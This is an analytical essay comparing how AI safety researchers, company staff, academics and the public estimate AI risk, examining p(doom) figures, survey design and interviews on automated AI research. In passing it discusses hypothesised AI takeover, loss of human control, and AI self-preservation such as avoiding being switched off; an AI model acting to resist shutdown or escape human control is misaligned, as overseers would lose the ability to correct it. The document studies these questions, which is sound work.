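# Why AI safety researchers and AI developers differ in their estimates of risk

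## The claim, the groups and the estimates being compared

AI safety researchers, whose main work is finding or reducing serious harm from AI, tend to report more concern about its dangers than the people who build and sell AI systems. The harms under discussion range from fraud and misinformation to weapons, loss of human control over AI, and human extinction. Governments, investors and the public take advice from both groups, so it matters to them why the advice differs. One explanation is that concern rises with a person's distance from commercial development. Competing explanations are that the groups examine different cases, ask for different evidence, respond to different incentives, or held different beliefs before they chose their work.

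Testing any of these explanations requires comparing estimates of the same risk, which is difficult to do with public statements about AI. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) In September 2026, Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the statement in full. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio, a British radio station. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems can build smarter versions of themselves.

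The two statements are consistent because they cover different systems and periods. "Low" describes the risk from existing models and their current uses, while "more than 10%" covers everything that anyone will build over ten years, including systems nobody has designed yet. A structural engineer can similarly pass a bridge for today's traffic and still expect it to fail under the lorries planned for the next decade. Hubinger's 10% can seem to contradict a product manager's remark that the current Claude is safe, but Hubinger might well accept that remark.

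### Three meanings of "risk estimate"

Hubinger's 10% is an extinction-risk estimate, a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Researchers often call this number p(doom). His "low" is a judgement of model-level risk, the chance of serious harm from one system as people now use it. Many surveys measure what could be called general concern, for example by asking whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks or which problem worries a respondent most. The answers aren't tied to a specific outcome or deadline, and often don't include a probability.

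Figures described as p(doom) can refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given 10–20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher than that of Hubinger, his head of alignment science, but this doesn't show that Amodei is more worried, since a future can go really badly while most people survive it. Another figure from the same summer covers a still broader range of outcomes. In a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A respondent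 could give that estimate of catastrophe while thinking extinction very unlikely.

One person's estimates can span the same range. In a 2023 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). In the same interview he put his overall figure nearer to "50-50", as Fortune (2023) quoted him. A writer could use the interview to present safety researchers as moderate or extreme, depending on which number they cited.

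Conditions cause trouble too. Consider only the route to extinction that runs through superintelligence. Let S be the arrival of superintelligence within ten years, L a permanent loss of human control over it, and E human extinction. Then

P(E) = P(S) × P(L, given S) × P(E, given S and L).

Suppose two researchers both think that superintelligence would bring a 50% chance of humans losing control, and that a loss of control would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. One gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within the decade, and so estimates a 15% risk of extinction. The other gives it an 8% chance, and so estimates 2%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common enough. The two researchers agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and their estimates differ sevenfold because they forecast technical progress differently. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher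 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that some researchers put extinction at effectively zero because they doubt that the field is on course for the jump in capability that the warnings describe. When Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he would expect a permanent loss of control if people built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he was giving P(L, given S) under a further condition, so readers can't infer his p(doom) from that sentence.

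General concern is the easiest of the three to confuse with the others, because surveys also report it in percentages. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them, and about 3% named existential risk. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cited that result as evidence that such fears are not new. Both figures could hold for the same population, because the 3% is a share of people while the 5% is a probability. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which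 is already here. The 3% also excludes worries about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately and which made up 4% of answers.

The wording of a question also affects the estimates. When the 2022 survey asked specifically about extinction through humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%, even though this is only one kind of extinction from AI and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Respondents evidently did not have a settled estimate in mind, so a gap of a few points between two groups who answered differently worded questions may mean very little.

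Concern also depends on how far ahead a person thinks it is appropriate to worry. Grace (2017), who founded AI Impacts, suspected that many AI researchers assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive. When they meet someone who is worried, they would infer that this person expects dangerous AI soon and dismiss the worry as a technical mistake. Two people with identical forecasts could then report opposite levels of concern. Grace offered this as a weak impression, and it fits the debate of 2017 better than that of 2026, when people like Hubinger are worried about the next ten years.

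### Five groups of people

The phrase "safety researchers versus developers" suggests two camps. At least five groups take part in the argument.

Capability and product staff train the models, run the computing systems behind them and turn them into products. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Safety staff at the companies study and test the models their colleagues build and try to correct the problems they find. They include Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic.

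Executives decide what a company builds and when it releases a model, and they speak to investors, regulators and customers at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether their public statements overstate or understate the risk they see. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules to slow it. OpenAI meanwhile went on training a more powerful model.

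Academic machine-learning researchers supply most of the answers in the large surveys. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the sample included scientists from other fields who apply AI as a tool. Many in this group have no particular expertise in frontier models or safety. Safety researchers outside companies work at nonprofits, government institutes and university centres. People can move between these groups, so any sorting of them needs a date. Christiano, for example, ran a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center in 2023 and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

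Comparing safety researchers with developers obscures the safety staff at AI companies, who belong to both groups. When Marks wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", he was counting himself and his colleagues as developers, but a survey might as easily count them as safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, sorted 111 experts by professional role into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Someone with Hubinger's job could be classed as either a safety researcher or an industry professional. Counting alarmed safety staff as developers makes the average developer look more worried, which narrows the gap between the groups. Counting them as safety researchers widens it, and hides the fact that some of the most alarmed people in the field work for a frontier company, one of the handful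 that train the most capable models.

Safety researchers at AI companies are also the most useful group for telling the explanations apart. They share an employer and a financial interest in its success with the product staff, but they do the same kind of work as safety researchers elsewhere. Their estimates should be close to those of their product colleagues if the employer shapes judgement, and close to those of safety researchers at nonprofits if the work does.

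### The claim that distance raises concern

The strongest form of the distance claim is that ties to commercial development reduce concern, so concern rises step by step as those ties loosen. If this is true, executives and product staff would report the least concern, company safety staff somewhat more, and people in universities and nonprofits the most. A product engineer who moved to a university would also become more worried, even without learning anything new about AI.

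It is hard to find anyone who has defended that version at length. The closest academic argument comes from the sociology of technology, though it concerns a different quantity, doubt. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) draws on earlier work on nuclear missile guidance to describe how doubt varies with a person's distance from the technical work. The people who produce the technical knowledge are uncertain because they know how much judgement went into it. The programme's managers and users, one step removed, are the most confident, and their low uncertainty is the trough in the title. Doubt rises again among outsiders who oppose the programme or favour a rival technology.

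O'Donovan and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They cite MacKenzie for the prediction that those closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one stage removed, and they conclude that we should be sceptical of assessments by anyone with a financial or political stake. Only the advice about stakes resembles the distance claim. MacKenzie's curve of uncertainty dips and then rises with distance, so doubt is high both among those closest to the technology and among those far from it. Uncertainty also differs from concern. An engineer who admits that nobody knows what the next model will do might take this as grounds for alarm or for waiting to see. O'Donovan and colleagues read their results as support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", a phrase of the sociologist Harry Collins, but their evidence is mainly the variety of worries among researchers, who could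 each be quite sure of their own.

Some evidence points towards the distance claim. In the same survey, researchers in firms agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than the researchers at frontier companies. Explosive progress is the main route to the scenario Hubinger fears, so the company researchers in this group were more likely to accept a common reason for alarm. Marks, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one insider's impression, but if the strong claim were right, senior employees would be less concerned than junior ones.

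Distance from the industry also can't explain why someone changes their mind while keeping the same job. Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal professor and a pioneer of deep learning, once said he was not concerned about an existential threat from self-improving superintelligence, in an interview that AI Impacts includes in a collection of such remarks. By 2023 he was among the best-known people warning about it, and he was still a professor in Montréal. A weaker claim may still be true, that commercial ties push estimates down among people with similar expertise who answer the same question.

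### Four rival explanations

Alternatively, the two sides may be examining different cases. Safety researchers look for the most harmful behaviour that any user or situation could bring out of a system, while product teams look at how the system behaves in ordinary use. Both can describe the same system accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe.

Another explanation is that they disagree about evidence. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, objected to Hubinger's 10% estimate, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. His objection applies to any numerical estimate, so a person could share it while being quite unsure whether AI is safe.

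Incentives might change what people believe, or only what they say. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests an effect on speech. Whether incentives raise or lower developers' stated estimates is also open to dispute, since critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using frightening predictions to raise their valuations. Selection could also explain the whole gap, without any job changing anyone's mind, if people who already fear AI go into safety work and people who don't fear it go into product work.

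These explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions. The table lists what each would predict if it were the main cause of the gap.

| Main cause of the gap | When both sides answer the same precise question | When a person changes employer | Safety staff inside companies should resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from commerce | Gap remains | Concern changes with the new commercial ties | Product colleagues |
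| Worst-case or typical-case focus | Gap shrinks sharply | Little change unless the tasks change | Outside safety researchers |
| Evidence standards | Gap remains until both accept the same burden of proof | Little change | Outside safety researchers |
| Incentives on speech | Gap shrinks if answers are anonymous | Public statements change quickly, private beliefs do not | Product colleagues in public, outside safety researchers in private |
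| Incentives on belief | Gap remains even if answers are anonymous | Beliefs drift towards the new employer's interest | Product colleagues |
| Selection | Gap remains, and is already there on the first day of work | Little change, since the belief came before the job | Outside safety researchers |

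## What surveys show about concern and employer

If ties to commercial development reduce concern, AI researchers at companies should report less concern than those at universities when answering the same question. Three surveys allow that comparison, and none shows a clear difference between the two groups in concern about catastrophe. In the only survey that counted safety researchers separately, they were far more worried than either group.

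### Seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry

The survey with a separate category is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which Severin Field ran during a summer fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, safety researchers from the ERA fellowship and roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts.

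Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for the seven most relevant to concern. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
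| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

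The first row follows the order that the distance claim predicts, with industry the least concerned, but the difference between academics and industry is small, and so are the groups. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7) and every average for industry is a whole number of fourteenths (3.57 is 50/14), which fits seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. The published percentages for each type of job fit a total of 86 people, about 57 of them academics. The total is probably lower than the survey's 111 respondents because only 87 of them reached the last third of the survey.

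Whether a small gap means anything depends on its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance would typically produce between two samples drawn from the same population. If answers have a standard deviation of s and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ people, then

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The standard deviation across all respondents was 1.19. With 14 people from industry and 57 academics, the gap between the two groups is 0.30, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.36. Even if the two populations held identical views, samples of this size would differ by 0.30 or more about 40% of the time. The gap between the seven safety researchers and the 57 academics is 1.70, more than three times its standard error of about 0.48, so chance is a poor explanation for it despite the small sample.

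The other rows don't show concern rising or falling steadily from university to company either. Industry respondents were less worried than academics on the first three statements, equally worried on the fourth and more worried on the last three. They were the least inclined of any group to call safety work a waste of time. None of these differences between industry and academia exceeds 1.3 times its standard error, so the safest reading is that the survey was too small to detect a difference of this size if one exists.

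The gap for safety researchers is real, but the survey can't show whether safety work made anyone more worried. Most of these researchers came from the ERA fellowship, and people who apply to a safety fellowship usually take the danger seriously already. The survey therefore compares members of one programme with machine-learning authors at large, and safety staff at a frontier company might have given different answers.

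Field suggests that the gap also exists because many sceptics don't know the arguments. Respondents rated their knowledge of several safety concepts, and some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The better people knew the concept, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

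Familiarity with instrumental convergence is only weakly linked to concern, though. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers alone could account for most of this correlation, since they know their field's vocabulary and are also the most worried group. Suppose that eight safety researchers in a sample of 86 rate their familiarity at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, that everyone else averages about 1, and that familiarity has no connection with concern within either group. The correlation across the sample would still be close to −0.2.

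Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings raised concern little more than the news article did. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the argument once would persuade sceptics.

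### Companies and universities in two larger surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% among both academics and people in industry.

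Every respondent also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People in industry gave a median of 12.75% to extremely good outcomes and 30% to outcomes that were good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% among academics. For extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, the median was again 5% in both groups. Researchers in industry thus expected somewhat more benefit from AI but did not consider catastrophe less likely.

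Equal medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 30% of one group and 49% of another answered 10% or more, both groups could still have a median of 5%. The medians could therefore match despite a moderate difference between companies and universities, but probably not despite one as large as the gap for safety researchers.

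The median did vary with other characteristics. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave extinction a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that the causation could run either way, since people who are already worried may think about the question more. Their figures for the people who had thought more are also inconsistent. In one table, 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, which would make the group's median higher than 10%, but another table gives what appears to be the same group a median of 5% for that outcome.

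O'Donovan and colleagues compared sectors on a wider range of attitudes. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors. They report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260.

Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, which is the result that most clearly favours the distance claim.

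Academic and industry researchers barely differed on several other questions. Similar shares agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Some 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. The industry researchers supported this at a similar rate even though such a rule would mainly restrict companies like their employers.

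O'Donovan and colleagues report differences between sectors for some worries but not for existential risk, though their test could have missed a modest difference there. Only about 126 people named it, and at most 23% of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations. With these numbers, a gap would probably have needed to be at least about 1.4 percentage points to reach statistical significance, which is large compared with the 3.4% of respondents who named existential risk overall.

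Researchers' views differed more by what they expected of the technology than by where they worked. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI evidently makes some people afraid and others impatient, and their employers' commercial interests poorly predict which reaction they have.

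### Which company employees answered

In all three surveys, "industry" can include both a scientist who trains models at a frontier company and one who applies machine learning at a bank. All three teams found most of their invitees through published papers, so they reached company staff who publish research and largely missed the product managers, salespeople and executives whose work is closest to revenue. Company researchers who publish have much in common with academics, including the conferences they attend, so similar answers from the two groups don't show whether people who sell AI are less worried.

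Company researchers were also less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. The overall response rate was 15%, even though the team paid respondents $50. The invitation said only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress, so as not to attract people with strong views on risk.

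Giving the industry answers more weight would hardly change the overall median, since industry and academia had the same median. Weighting also wouldn't correct for any differences between the company researchers who ignored the survey email and those who replied. Busy engineers who find the subject silly may have deleted the email, in which case the true industry median is below 5%. Worried employees may equally have preferred not to discuss their employer's technology with strangers, which would mean the true median is higher.

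### Why one question yields 3% and another 5%

The 3% who named existential risk as their greatest worry and the 5% median for extinction measure different things, and they also come from opposite kinds of question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question and allowed one answer. Respondents counted toward the 3% only if they thought of existential risk unprompted and ranked it above every other worry about AI. Even the most common answer, malicious use, reached only 10.6%.

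The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put 3,718 replies into about 50 categories, including existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These five total 12%, or somewhat less if some replies counted in more than one category. Present and near-term harms lead whether the categories are narrow or broad, but by a smaller margin than the 3.4% for existential risk alone suggests. Fear of advanced AI could have ranked first if the team had merged these five categories and left the others separate, but nearly 25% of replies mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

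Respondents asked for the probability of extinction don't have to weigh it against other concerns, and even those who have never thought about it must give a number. Someone who considers extinction far-fetched but can't rule it out may write 5% for lack of a better figure. The median therefore shows that most AI researchers won't call extinction impossible or negligible when asked directly, but not that they think about it at work.

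Grace and colleagues listed 11 troubling scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. More than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for each scenario, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and 86% did so for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Those respondents only had to judge the event plausible, not rank it above misinformation or fraud.

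Agreement with a general statement can mislead, because the same person can be counted as sceptical or worried depending on the statement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Presumably they thought the danger was real but smaller than the strongest warnings imply.

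Small changes to a question also affect the answers, even within a single type of question. Grace and colleagues gave random groups of respondents different versions of the extinction question. The version about humans losing control of AI drew a median of 10%, as it had in 2022, while the general version and one limited to the next 100 years drew 5%. Estimates of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named the year in which its chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

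Grace and colleagues discuss a more extreme case from research on the general public. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave far lower estimates when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers work with small probabilities more often, so their estimates may depend less on the wording.

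These effects make some popular summaries untenable. Responsible AI UK's short account of the survey by O'Donovan's team is headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The survey supports the narrower conclusion that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, because respondents who put it second would count as unconcerned.

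In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% preferred faster progress. The comparison suggests growing unease, although the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher's preferred pace also does not reliably show how much risk they see. Some might want a slowdown because of job losses, and others might fear extinction but oppose a slowdown because they believe a less careful country would take the lead.

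### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Some researchers object to asking for probabilities of extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people Grace's team invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them seemed to come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. Not every AI researcher accepts that, and he argued that once respondents have to assume it, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk, and of policies to reduce it, instead of a poll about how much to worry.

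Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey and complained that its questions never specified how AI would cause human extinction. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not want such questions to crowd out others. She answered the charge of bias by citing her published case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and by saying that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people suppose.

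Dietterich is right that many researchers would not assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked in 2024 whether AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took no side. Several questions in the survey that produced the 5% median rested on that assumption, including the one about long-run outcomes. The three extinction questions did not, yet 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on those, compared with 38% on the question about long-run outcomes. The instruction to make the assumption therefore probably did not cause that median.

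His demand for careful analysis is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The team reasonably cites this as evidence that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the probabilities came from people who had not studied the question closely.

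The objection matters less for the comparison between employers. If the wording raised everyone's estimate by a similar amount, 5% would overstate the risk AI researchers believe in, but estimates from companies and universities would still be similar. The wording could hide a real gap only if it swayed people in industry more than it swayed academics, and neither Dietterich nor van Erven suggested that it did.

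### Safety leaders, forecasters and the public

The highest estimates come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, most of them prominent in AI safety or related fields, to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The organisers caution that such a group consists largely of people who had already decided the danger was worth their attention.

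Two sets of forecasts help put the 25% in context. One comes from a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. The other comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which the Forecasting Research Institute reports answers given in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, with separate questions for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

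| Respondents | When asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential-risk specialists in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
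| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The same catastrophe, rapid progress | 10% |
| Attendees of the safety summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The safety leaders' median is five times that of the AI authors, partly because the safety leaders were asked a broader question. It covered every cause, and one attendee said that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a civilisational collapse. It also counted any permanent disempowerment, whereas Grace and colleagues specified a severe kind comparable to extinction. Another attendee put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely,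 but was not sure that it would be bad. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed in that time.

Expectations about the speed of progress probably explain more of the difference. The median safety leader gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could take over more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. In the 2023 survey, AI authors gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2116. People who don't expect such systems until after 2100 have little reason to predict that these systems will cause a disaster before then.

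The panel's median expert estimate was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a fivefold increase with no change in the experts' employers or professions. That increase is as large as the ratio between the safety leaders' estimates and the AI authors'. Among the safety leaders, however, those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of risk (the correlation was −0.25), so timing can't be the only thing that divides them. In the 2022 tournament, where everyone forecast the same event, specialists in existential risk gave estimates not far above those of AI experts. There were only 15 specialists, and the two groups' margins of error overlap widely.

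Safety specialists may also adjust their answers to suit their colleagues. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, an online forum post, recalled taking a 2020 survey of researchers in alignment and long-term strategy. The commenter had felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions where they expected respected peers to say 10%, and worried about making their community look odd, but gave their real estimate anyway. Others may have lowered their answers, and in a group where high estimates are normal, some may raise them.

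The public are further from AI development than any researcher, so if concern rises with distance, they might be expected to be the most concerned. Surveys of general attitudes find that they are. Only 9% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

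The public likes AI less than AI researchers do, but is less inclined to expect it to cause a major accident. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

None of the three surveys shows how safety researchers at AI companies compare with product staff at the same companies or with safety researchers at nonprofits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offered "industry" and "AI safety" as alternative answers, and the two larger surveys compared people only by sector.

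## How people inside the leading AI companies see the risk

Interviews suggest that researchers at frontier AI companies take at least one major risk, the automation of AI research, at least as seriously as academics do. If people worry less the closer they work to commercial AI development, we would expect these researchers to worry less than academics, because they work closer to it than most people who answered the large surveys.

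### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that could help develop more advanced AI. Such systems might start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last did, until the process no longer needs people. The team had invited 182 researchers. Of the 25 who accepted, seven had written papers on the subject or on AI tools for research, eight came from relevant workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations.

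Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would make other dangers arrive sooner. In 18 interviews, participants described it as amplifying other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead.

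The few participants who expressed little concern were largely academics. But all but five participants put automated research among the gravest risks, so at least four of the nine academics did. Company and university researchers differed more over whether AI could automate research through steady improvement or would first need a conceptual breakthrough.

| Where participants worked | Number | View of the path to automated AI research |
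|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at frontier companies | 4 | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) later found that 12 of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Three of the five people in the last row worked for a technology company or a start-up outside the frontier group. They tended to see obstacles even though they also had commercial employers, which suggests that confidence in rapid progress is specific to frontier companies rather than shared across business. However, three people is a very small sample.

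Both camps had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, because much of it is a vast search through possible settings for a model. One frontier-company researcher expected gradual change that outsiders could observe, and criticised the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement working.

Company researchers' confidence that AI will soon automate its own development could explain their concern, even if they are no gloomier than academics about what powerful AI would do. Someone who expects this to happen soon will give a higher estimate of extinction risk within ten years than a sceptical professor will, even if the two agree about everything that would follow superintelligence. Field similarly found that participants disagreed over whether AI could improve itself past human level, and separately over whether that would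 turn out well.

### Why company researchers expected faster progress

Participants most often attributed the difference in views to first-hand experience. One researcher who had left a frontier company said that people inside remember what models could do two and four years ago, as well as sceptics' objections from the time that "just turned out to be false". Company staff also see new models before anyone else. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for their own use, and only four expected a public release. If those ten are right, academics will be judging the risk on out-of-date evidence while company researchers see the latest models.

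Seeing AI improve quickly at one task may still mislead people about how quickly it will improve at another. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will transform a field, so it is hard to train a model to do it. A company engineer who watches AI write better code every month is learning mostly about its ability to carry out research. Yet the same student expected AI to discover much more efficient ways of pretraining models within one or two years, which is quick progress by most people's standards.

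Company leaders also encourage staff to discuss the subject. A frontier-company researcher said that leaders raised these worries openly and unprompted. This counts against the idea that commercial employers stop people from thinking about danger, at least when the danger lies in the future. It also means that researchers at one company hear the same arguments from the same managers, so their judgements aren't independent. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did.

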